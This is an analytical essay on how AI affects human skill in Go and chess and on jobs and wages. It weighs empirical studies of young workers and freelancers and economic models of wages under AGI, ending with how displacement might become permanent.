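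Ashe goes too far in saying there is no evidence of understanding, because the replies to unexpected moves are some evidence. But the objection does limit the result. Professionals have become better at openings, perhaps because opening ideas recur from game to game while mid-board fights hardly ever do. Players are also scored using KataGo, which many professionals train with, so those who learn to play like it will score well. This matters less because KataGo's judgement is so much better than theirs. Lee has no doubt that players improved. 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*, reports that he told an audience in September 2026 that the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, today's top player, was like that between heaven and earth, and that Go had shown how quickly people's ability rises as they learn from AI.

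Assessments from the anniversary year are mostly positive about Go but less so about the life around it. *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, in the South Korean national daily 세계일보, reports that Go has not disappeared, though some people feared in 2016 that it would. However, an official of the Korean Go association says that the custom of meeting to study has faded and that a long-established study group of professionals has lost its base. Young players once learned manners and attitude from a master along with technique, but now they can study alone. Ryu Dong-wan, who trains about 30 hopefuls aged 11 to 19, said in 경향신문's *류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’* that children who keep getting the answer from a program may lose the ability to think for themselves.

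Lee (2024) says in *8 years later* that Go became more popular in Korea after the match. This is a former champion's impression, published on the website of the company that built AlphaGo, so it is much weaker evidence than the membership figures for chess.

### What the audience pays for

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo on live television and won 2–1. He received a two-stone handicap because he considers it impossible to beat AI on even terms. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* puts his fees and bonuses at 250 million won, or about $180,000. Better Go was available for free on any good computer, but the sponsors paid for a person playing under pressure. Shin threw away a nearly certain win in the first game, then came back to win the next two.

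Chess audiences don't care mainly about the quality of the moves, or they would watch engines play each other. Ashe reckons that the yearly computer chess championship draws a few hundred viewers at most. The organisers of Norway Chess 2025 claim 271 million social media views for the moment when the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, won a classical game. Both numbers are rough, and one person can account for many views, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

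The main reason to be careful about applying the lesson of chess to writing, music and code is that much of this work serves some other purpose. A chess game is a contest between two people, which a machine can't supply however well it plays, but a company that buys payroll software wants the payroll to come out right. Wade (2024), in *Is AI a Threat to Human Creativity?*, makes a similar distinction. He thinks no machine can make human creativity pointless, because one artist's work doesn't displace another's, as Bach's didn't displace Vivaldi's. But people commission websites, advertisements and press releases for other ends, and a cheap, adequate machine will do for these. Wade expects a future of weekend watercolourists alongside an elite whose work sells partly because a human made it.

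That argument has no data behind it, but it fits what has happened in chess, which has millions of amateurs and a few dozen people who live well on prizes. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that screenwriting and recorded music, which anyone can copy, are more exposed than choreography and comedy, where much of the value comes from performers being there in person. A singer may therefore keep her concerts but lose her income from background music.

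The value of human origin also depends on whether buyers can check it. Chess websites compare players' moves with an engine's and ban those who match it too closely. At important online Go tournaments during the pandemic, cameras stopped nearly all the cheating, although Ashe thinks a determined cheat could easily have got round them. Nobody can check a short story against an engine's choices in this way, because there is no best next sentence, so readers are left to guess, as they were with the Commonwealth prize. The streaming users who told Deezer they would skip AI tracks can do so only if someone labels the tracks. A survey answer also doesn't commit them to anything, and some would probably listen anyway if the human song cost more.

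### Learning from the machine and leaning on it

People can continue an activity but stop doing the hard part. Ashe began teaching at an online Go school in 2020. Its practice league had no ratings or prizes, so the teachers did not expect cheating. Soon they saw pupils playing better than their teachers could. Ashe now estimates that about half the pupils used AI in at least one game and one in ten did so habitually.

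In later conversations, pupils mostly said they had used the program out of curiosity and laziness. When they got stuck on an annoying move, their eyes would wander to the second monitor, where the program was already running. Others didn't want to look incompetent in front of the school. Ashe was most shocked that the pupils believed they were still in control and improving, and saw the program as a tool that brought out their own latent ability.

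These are one teacher's estimates, based on suspiciously good moves and confessions, and Ashe says the essay is meant to convey an impression from anecdotes. Nobody measured how the pupils played with and without the program. The explanation is still plausible, because recognising a good move when a program shows it is much easier than finding one alone. A commenter on the essay compares this to the difference between checking a mathematical proof and constructing one. Someone who only checks answers will feel that every one is obvious and will hardly improve.

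Learning from one's own mistakes may also explain why Ashe's pupils and the professionals Shin and colleagues studied responded so differently to the same kind of program. Professionals play tournament games without help and study them with the program afterwards, so the mistakes they review are their own. The pupils let the program play, so they made no mistakes to learn from. If so, the harm depends on when people consult the machine, which a teacher can influence.

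Cao makes a similar distinction for art. Generative AI lets people produce more, but they contribute more to the work only if their own reasons guide it as it develops. Someone who types many prompts and picks the best result may only be choosing among possibilities the system generated. Cao also warns that people who lose access to the model may no longer be able to make such work.

In *The threat of AI*, Wefing (2024) fears that people will lose motivation as well as skill. He expects them to compare themselves with a machine that never struggles, see their own struggles as failings, and wonder why they should bother. Chess is strong evidence against this as a general rule, since millions of people enjoy a game that their phones play far better than they do. But Wefing's worry does fit the pupils who couldn't bear to look incompetent. It also fits a writing professor's account, which another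 commenter on Ashe's essay passes on. The professor recognised two students' stories as AI-written, and one of the students said in tears that she loved writing but was afraid of looking stupid. She had asked for a grammar check, then accepted line edits, and finally let the program rewrite the whole piece.

Programmers who commented on the essay disagree about how AI is changing their work. One, with more than a decade of experience before AI, says that odd technical snags used to take up over 60% of the time and that the work is now mostly design, which he presents as a move up to senior work. But he adds that junior engineers now prompt without having learned from those snags, so they can't see the problems they are creating. Another recalls younger colleagues who let a model write their code and got stuck as soon as it produced a bug it couldn't fix. A third thinks many engineers play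 down how much they rely on the models, partly because they fear for their jobs. People who comment on an essay about dependence on AI aren't a representative sample of programmers, so we can't judge from their remarks how common any of this is.

### What lasts

People have kept playing games for pleasure after machines surpassed them, in chess for almost thirty years. They will probably keep singing, writing poems and programming for fun too, since people who do these things for their own sake don't need to be the best at them. But Wade points out that many people who write or design today can practise all day only because they are paid to, and they may do much less of it if the pay stops, even if they enjoy it. Chess had few such people to lose, because hardly anyone ever played it for a living.

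Paid work has lasted where customers want a particular human being, as in top-level competition and broadcasting. Go teachers still have pupils, but they now mostly explain the program's answers instead of supplying their own. We can't tell from chess whether people will pay extra for human novels, songs or software on any scale. Machines have written passable prose for only a few years, and the employment figures cover only the early effects.

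The effect on skill will take longest to show. Nearly all the professionals in Shin and colleagues' data had learned Go before AlphaGo, and they used the program to improve judgement they already had. Ryu's oldest trainees were about nine when Lee lost, and the youngest were babies. One ten-year-old who won a junior world title last year told 경향신문 that he hardly uses AI except to prepare openings before a tournament, because he thinks he needs real games more.

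## Loss of work and income: how it happens and how far it has gone

Economic displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or income when machines take over tasks that people used to do for pay. Unlike with chess, many people make a living from writing, illustration and programming, and they could lose that income even if they enjoy the work just as much as before.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Machines usually take over part of a job at a time. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, models production as a set of tasks, each done either by people or by capital, which includes machines and software. In this model, a job is a bundle of tasks. A contract translator, for example, reads the original, drafts a translation, looks up legal terms, checks the result and answers the client's questions. A language model might take over the drafting and leave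 the rest to the translator.

When automation moves a task from people to capital, it reduces the demand for human work, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But it also makes production cheaper. Customers can then buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else, and either can create work for people. Sometimes new tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as supervising coding agents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

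In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always lowers the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Whether it also lowers the demand for labour depends on how much it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Applying the model to industry data, the two economists attribute three decades of slower employment growth to faster displacement of workers by automation (especially in manufacturing), slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth. So new tasks don't arrive at a fixed rate, and although they made up for automation in one period, they may not in the next.

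### When cheaper work means more work

Suppose an illustrator charges $500 for a commission that takes her 10 hours. AI takes over some of the tasks, which cuts her time to 4 hours, and the price falls in proportion, to $200. She still earns $50 an hour. Whether illustrators as a group have as many hours of work as before depends on how many more commissions people order at the lower price.

Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* stays constant, a price that falls to 0.4 of its old level multiplies the number of commissions by 0.4^(−*e*). Each commission needs 0.4 times as many hours, so total human hours change by the factor

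0.4 × 0.4^(−*e*) = 0.4^(1−*e*)

If customers used to order 100 commissions, which took 1,000 hours, the results are:

| Elasticity *e* | Commissions | Human hours | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 158 | 632 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 250 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 395 | 1,581 | 1.58 |

The same technology therefore destroys more than a third of the work in one market and adds more than half in another. Something like this has happened within single industries. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Automation at first increased employment in these industries because demand was highly elastic. Later, when people had most of what they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only a little, and jobs disappeared. Bessen points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* that all three industries have spent more decades gaining jobs than losing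 them.

If Bessen is right, a trade's prospects depend largely on how much unmet demand there is for what it makes. There may be a lot of software that nobody has ordered because it costs too much, whereas a company needs only so many press releases. But these are guesses, and it is hard to know how much more people will buy at a lower price until the price has fallen.

The example assumes that the price falls by the same proportion as the hours. If the AI company charges almost as much for its share of the work as the illustrator did, the price might fall by only 10%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, orders would then rise by just 17%, and human hours would fall to 0.4 × 0.9^(−1.5), or about 0.47 of what they were. A machine that does part of a job for slightly less than a human charges can therefore reduce employment more than one that does the same part almost for free.

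This holds only while people still do some of each commission. According to the formula, when demand is elastic, human hours keep growing as the human part of each commission shrinks. But once that part is zero, customers can use the machine directly, and extra demand gives the illustrator no work.

The example also leaves out competition among illustrators. If AI lets less skilled people do the remaining four hours, more people will compete for the work and the hourly rate will probably fall, even if total hours rise. But customers will spend what they save, which creates jobs in other trades. Bessen expects this to prevent mass unemployment, but he warns that workers may have to make disruptive moves into new industries and learn new skills.

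### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for displacement in the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They divided occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models. The exposed occupations include software development and customer service.

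From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. The paper's headline figure of 19% is how far employment in the exposed group is below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). That gap combines the 11% fall in the exposed occupations with the growth in the others.

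Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Firms mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing those they already had. Base pay hardly changed. The people who lost out are therefore mainly people who were never hired, who are harder to count than people who lose a job.

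Records of how people use Claude link the gap more closely to AI. Young people's employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is what the task model predicts.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Education makes an even bigger difference. Without adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces the fall to 9 points, and also adjusting for remote work and interest rates reduces it to 8. The last estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, so its 95% confidence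 interval runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3, which includes both no effect and the full 18-point fall.

However, adjusting for education may hide a real effect. Language models are good at written knowledge, which is also much of what colleges teach. If AI harms young graduates for that reason, the adjustment also removes some of AI's effect.

Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired*, a working paper published by the US Census Bureau, reports that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Employment there fell by 12% over ten quarters, mainly because of the drop in hiring.

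An immediate drop seems a little too fast for AI to be the cause, though. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* notes that just 3.7% of firms said they used AI when the Census Bureau first asked, in September 2023, ten months after the release. Workers may have used chatbots without their employers' knowledge, and some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon. But few firms can have replaced their recruits with AI by then.

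### Remote work as a rival explanation

The pandemic also changed office work, largely in the same jobs that are most exposed to AI. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) find a correlation of 0.77 between occupations' rankings for AI exposure and for suitability to remote work, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. Researchers who look only at AI may therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

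Remote work could reduce junior hiring because senior staff need more time to supervise people they don't see, and juniors learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues. Firms hire beginners partly for the skills they will develop, so slower learning makes them a worse investment.

Lambert and Schindler tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They compared occupations two standard deviations apart in exposure to AI or to remote work. Taken separately, each kind of exposure predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. In their example, about one in 20 new hires for financial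 analyst jobs had shifted from a junior to a senior worker by 2025, relative to carpentry.

The timing also favours remote work as the explanation. The blog post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that in all four countries the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York reached a similar conclusion: firms had become less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes work by the economist Joshua Mask, who finds lower earnings among new workers in jobs exposed to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

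However, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the same measure of remote work that Lambert and Schindler use, their estimate for the youngest workers fell only from 18 points to 15. The two papers may disagree partly because one measures the number of young people in a job and the other measures the proportion of juniors among new hires. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the losses were concentrated where people hand tasks over to Claude, or why the gap grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after offices had adjusted to the pandemic. I think remote work probably explains much of the early decline in junior hiring and AI a growing part of the later decline, but nobody has yet separated the two effects convincingly.

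Lambert and Schindler don't rule out a strong effect of AI. They see their result as a reason for optimism, because firms can learn to supervise and train juniors remotely, whereas helping juniors would take more drastic policies if AI were the main cause.

### Unemployment among graduates

If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, their unemployment should rise. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines government survey data for June to August 2026, when that year's graduates were looking for jobs. It compares these months with earlier summers because young graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

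Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 compared with older graduates, or with young people who had no degree. Official figures leave out people who want a job but haven't looked for one recently, so the researchers also counted these "sidelined" graduates. Including them added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still did not rise significantly in 2026. The researchers found some sign that unemployment was higher in occupations that allow remote work.

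This result is more compatible with the payroll data than it seems. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café isn't counted as a software developer or as unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026, when 5.6% of recent graduates were unemployed and 42% were underemployed, meaning they had jobs that don't usually require a degree. Many graduates were underemployed long before ChatGPT, so the 42% doesn't measure AI's effect, but it indicates how much underemployment an unemployment rate can miss. The survey Fairlie and Wu used is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a moderate change.

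The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market for young people. Unemployment has risen over three years among those with and without degrees, even though those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This comparison suggests a wider cause, but it can't rule out an additional effect from AI in a few occupations.

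Graduates may not be the main losers. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses American survey data and finds that the numbers of workers under 30 and of workers without degrees fell in more exposed occupations, while the number of graduates rose. Graduates' hourly earnings rose by about 2.6% after inflation, and those of workers aged 30 to 49 by about 3%. But graduates' unemployment also rose, by 0.55 percentage points, so some lost their jobs while others did better.

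### Writers, translators and musicians

Freelancers could be expected to lose income sooner than salaried staff, because they have no employer to protect them from a fall in demand and their customers can switch to a machine from one commission to the next. There is some evidence that they did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelance platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so writers probably also earned less per job.

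Those are small losses, but they came from the first version of ChatGPT, which wrote much worse prose than current models do. The report also cites more recent research that found demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. So AI can take work from some programmers and create it for others with closely related skills, but a translator can't easily move into machine-learning programming.

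Freelance platforms are a limited guide to creative work as a whole, because much of what people buy there is routine text. A novelist with loyal readers is in a very different position. Literary translators also have some protection if readers continue to prefer their work, as the avid readers of the 8,000-word excerpts did, but a publisher may decide that the cheaper version is good enough. Illustrators who work on small commissions are exposed in much the same way as freelance writers, but the platform figures for writing don't measure how much illustrators have lost.

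Deezer's figures give a rough upper limit on the streaming income that human musicians lose to AI-generated tracks, which drew about 0.5% of streams. If a service divides a fixed sum according to streams, human musicians could lose at most that share of their income, or $150 a year for someone who earns $30,000. Up to 70% of the AI tracks' streams were fraudulent, and if the service refuses to pay for those, the loss could be as low as $45.

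So having many machine-made songs on a platform doesn't by itself mean a large loss of income. But the result could be very different on a platform that, unlike Deezer, recommended them. Streaming figures also leave out music for advertisements, shops and videos, so they don't count the sales lost when businesses generate their own. The risk to composers of background music could therefore be much greater than those figures show.

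### What managers expect and executives claim

Employers can describe effects that haven't reached the statistics yet, but their answers are opinions about causes. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in summer 2026. About two thirds of them used AI daily or several times a week. They expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, especially at entry level.

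Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want more people with experience to oversee the machines. But managers expected to hire fewer experienced people too, although the effect was weaker. If the managers are right, experience offers relative protection but does not create new jobs.

The survey also included an experiment in which all the managers imagined that their firm had a lasting need for extra capacity. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, and the others read that it required judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Because the groups were random, the difference shows that the kind of task affects what managers say they would do, but they may act differently when they have a budget to meet.

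Other reports suggest a larger effect. In *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, Jacobs reports that 39% of more than 850 executives surveyed by the British Standards Institution said AI had already led to cuts in entry-level roles. KERA News reports that 47% of recent American graduates told the job site ZipRecruiter that AI had affected hiring in their field. Graduates usually can't know why their applications failed. Executives know more about why they cut jobs, but they may prefer to blame AI when the real cause is less flattering. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat for downsizing, though he has his own interest in defending it.

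Hiring plans can also change quickly. *The Capability Transfer* cites surveys of American employers in which the typical firm expected in the autumn to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but in the spring expected to hire 5.6% more.

Forecasts are even weaker evidence of what has happened. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that American unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years. That period isn't over, but unemployment would have to more than double by 2030 for his forecast to come true. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could displace 6 to 7% of the workforce, but only temporarily. Acemoglu told the Financial Times that AI developers have strong incentives to present their technology as transformative.

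### The size of the loss so far

In November 2026 the American unemployment rate was 4%, the lowest since January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The rate fell partly because 178,000 people left the workforce, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The same article reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and that hourly wages had risen by 3% in a year, the smallest gain in almost six years.

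AI isn't an obvious cause of the weak month. Hotels, restaurants and bars lost the most jobs, more than 26,000, and language models seem unlikely to replace people there first. Monthly payroll figures are also volatile, and the economy had added an average of 70,000 jobs a month during the year, compared with 9,700 in 2025. Investment in AI has also created jobs in factories and construction. One economist, Samuel Tombs of Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects firms' use of AI and higher interest rates to slow job growth in the first half of 2027.

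The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two studies of whole economies, from Denmark and the United States, that found no discernible connection between AI and overall employment. Jacobs reports that researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution reached much the same conclusion in 2025. In the ADP data, total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, a little less than the average of 6%.

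A simple calculation explains how a serious loss for one group can disappear in these totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths when ChatGPT came out. The gap between those occupations and the rest was 21 percentage points of their initial employment. As a share of all jobs, that is at most

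0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%, spread over three and a half years. This assumes that AI caused the whole gap, which is unlikely. The sample also contains more exposed occupations than the economy does, so the national figure is probably smaller still.

The loss could still matter more than its size suggests, because people learn to do senior jobs by doing junior ones. Lambert and Schindler warn that a lasting fall in early-career hiring would reduce the supply of experienced workers, and that people who start their careers in a bad job market can suffer for years. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will develop the experienced staff they still want if AI does the work that beginners used to learn from. A firm saves money by leaving the training to its competitors, but if every firm does this, too few people will be able to check what AI produces in ten or fifteen years.

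## What separates economic displacement from existential risk

People can undo most losses in the labour market, so few could be existential. For example, a firm that runs short of experienced staff in fifteen years can start training beginners again. To be existential, job loss would have to affect all of humanity, destroy most of what the future could hold, and be irreversible.

### From one occupation to nearly all work

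If machines took over all paid translation, many people would lose their living, and the trade might never return. But most people would still have their work, and those who would have become translators would do something else. The harm would not be broad or severe enough to count as existential, and humanity would keep its potential even if the trade never returned.

Losing most office work would be far more serious. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030. In that case, wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages elsewhere grow faster. Anthropic sells the technology it is modelling, and some people could lose everything even if the average fall is 11.5%. But even a much larger fall would leave most of the world's manual and care workers in their jobs.

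The greater danger at this scale may be political. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told the podcaster Liron Shapira, in *AI Will Take Our Jobs But SPARE Our Lives*, that the loss of factory jobs produced the working-class resentment that now shapes American politics. He expects office workers to react similarly, and says the Industrial Revolution led to communist revolutions in Russia and China.

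Unrest of this kind could contribute to an existential catastrophe without being one. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can increase other existential risks. If mass unemployment helped cause a nuclear war, for example, the war itself would be the catastrophe.

If machines took over nearly all paid work, the loss would be widespread enough to count as existential. Whether it would also be drastic enough depends on what people would live on without wages, which several economists have tried to model.

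### When machines can do every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens to wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. The paper divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by the computing power a machine needs to do them. As computing power grows, machines can do more complex tasks. Production needs a mixture of tasks, and doing more of one does little to make up for doing less of another.

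In this model people earn more than machines as long as

K / L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much as one worker on those tasks. When machines can do 80% of tasks, people stay scarce only if there are more than 4 units of capital per worker. At 90% it takes more than 9 units, at 99% more than 99, and at 100% no amount is enough. Wages therefore depend on a race. New capital makes the remaining human work more valuable, but each newly automated task crowds people into fewer tasks. If automation wins the race, a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns.

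Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No limit on complexity; machines master 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | A limit, which machines reach in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
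| Aggressive AGI | A limit, which machines reach in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines master many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The labour share falls only slightly under business as usual. In the two AGI scenarios, wages eventually stop growing while the economy grows by 18% a year, so the labour share falls towards zero. With 19 units of capital per worker, for example, it would be 1/20, or 5%.

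The most important assumption is whether the complexity of human work has a limit. Korinek and Suh think it might, because the brain's computing capacity is finite. But even without a limit, fast automation can depress wages for years, as in the fourth scenario. Wages can also fall suddenly: in one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations, with ten units of capital per worker, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%. So wages that are still rising are weak evidence that they will keep rising.

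Adding an input in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to the model makes wages eventually fall even under business as usual. Wages can recover after a collapse, however, if machines in the model also do the research that makes the economy more productive.

However, nobody in this model becomes poor when wages collapse, because a single representative household supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. The collapse could cause poverty only if the workers and the owners were different people.

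### The price of replacing a person

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that machines can do any kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't have to. Machines eventually take over all bottleneck work. Some supplementary work may stay with people, and his examples include literature, design and crafts. People would keep this work only because they did it too cheaply to be worth replacing.

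If AI can do a worker's job, the worker's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing someone takes 10 units of computing power, and each unit could earn $3,000 a year elsewhere, no employer will pay that person more than $30,000 a year. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this to the idea that humans might find it worthwhile to trade with ants.

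Wages are tied to a fixed amount of computing power per person, but output grows with total computing power, so labour's share of income falls to zero. This could take decades. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Machine capacity would have to grow between 1.5 million and 150 million times before 8 billion human brains made up only 5% of the combined total. The last thousandfold increase took a little under two decades, and at that pace labour's share could stay above 5% for another 35 to 50 years. That period would be shorter if programs could do the same work with less computing power than a brain.

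Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible if competitive markets already use everyone's labour efficiently.

This guarantee covers only the sum of all wages, so people with some skills can still lose a great deal. It also compares the AGI economy only with one that has no computing power. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation equal what workers would earn if no task had ever been automated. Wages collapse to that level from the higher level they reach while machines do part of the work and people must still do the rest, as has been the case for the past two centuries.

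### Wages too low to live on

Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if the zone without AI has to compete with machines for something else that is scarce. Matthew Barnett builds on that possibility in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He assumes that AGI can replace people in every job, and that production needs some things, such as land and energy, that investment can't expand. He starts from a standard equation for output,

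Y = A × L^a × K^b

where L now includes the work of AGI systems, A is the level of technology, and *a* and *b* add up to less than 1 because of the fixed resource. Competitive firms pay workers what one more worker would add to output. If labour and capital both grow by a factor *c*, wages change by a factor of *c*^(*a*+*b*−1).

With the invented values *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.3, a thousandfold increase in both labour and capital halves wages. If only labour grows, because railways take longer to build than software takes to copy, wages fall by 94%. Technology that doubles *A* would fully offset the halving, so the pessimistic result depends on technical progress slowing down while some resource stays scarce. Barnett expects this eventually, because even 1% annual productivity growth would, over 30,000 years, multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

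In this equation, labour as a whole always receives 60% of output. But after the thousandfold increase, AGI systems do 99.9% of the work, so human workers receive 0.06% of output.

In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve and the shortage of workers pushes wages back up. AGI removes that floor, since machines that use less energy than people do can keep working at wages people can't live on. Comparative advantage, the principle that even the less able party gains from trade, implies that people could still find work, but their pay might not be enough to buy food. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within a century, but he doesn't calculate these odds from the equation.

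All three models imply that human workers' share of income approaches zero once machines can do everything. Their results for wages differ, mainly because they make different assumptions about scarce resources and technical progress. None of them predicts when machines will reach that point, and Korinek and Suh take their timelines of 20 and 5 years from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton.

### Living on income that isn't wages

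Despite his forecast for wages, Barnett expects full automation to make most people much better off, because wages are only one source of income. He makes this argument with Besiroglu and Erdil in *Life after work* (2025). They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but simple arithmetic supports the possibility.

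Suppose the economy's income is 100 and the labour share is 60%, so workers get 60. After automation, income is 400 and the labour share is 5%, so workers get 20 in wages and the owners of capital get 380. If the government transfers 10% of capital income to workers, they get 38 more, for a total of 58, almost what they had before. If it transfers 20%, they get 76 more, for a total of 96, and the owners still keep 304.

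Workers break even when they receive 40/380, or about 10.5%, of capital income, either through a transfer or by owning that share of the capital. The outcome therefore depends on who owns the capital and who can enforce the transfer.

The rate is so low only because income quadruples. If automation raised income from 100 to 120, with the same 5% labour share, wages would total 6 and capital income 114. Workers would then need 47% of capital income to break even. In both cases the actual tax would have to be higher, because governments would lose most of their revenue from taxing wages and still have to pay for schools and hospitals.

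If the owners and their data centres are in a few countries, workers elsewhere may lose their wages and have no government that can tax the owners' income. Full automation could then make one country's workers rich and leave another's destitute. That would be a terrible injustice, but it could be temporary if the destitute workers had enough political or military power to demand a share, or if the rich countries chose to help.

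Losing nearly all paid work would not necessarily be a drastic loss. Even a badly managed transition, unlike extinction, can be reversed while people still hold power. Voters who get nothing from automation can elect a government that taxes it, and governments can correct payments to the public that are set at the wrong level.

### When displacement could become permanent

Employees who stop work cost their employers money, and a general strike can bring down a government. Workers lose this leverage when machines can do their work. Restrepo points out that if half the population stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

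People without jobs can still vote, go to court and own property. Pensioners, for example, can't strike to defend their income, but their votes help protect it. These rights work only if somebody enforces them, however, and governments now rely on tax officials, police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order. Restrepo lists policing and national security among the bottleneck work that machines would take over. If machines did that work, whoever controlled them might be able to ignore an election.

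Displacement could become permanent once people can no longer withhold work, vote out a policy or otherwise enforce their share. Workers in the invented economy could then fall from 96 to 20, or lower if wages kept falling, with no way to get the transfer back. Barnett himself warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution and be unable to live on what they could earn.

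Passing this point wouldn't automatically be an existential catastrophe. Those in control might keep paying, and people might live comfortably for centuries as dependants. By Greaves's measure, whether it was a catastrophe depends on how far the expected value of the future falls once people's comfort relies on somebody else's goodwill. It would fall a lot if mass poverty or starvation became likely, but perhaps only a little if the payments were secure.

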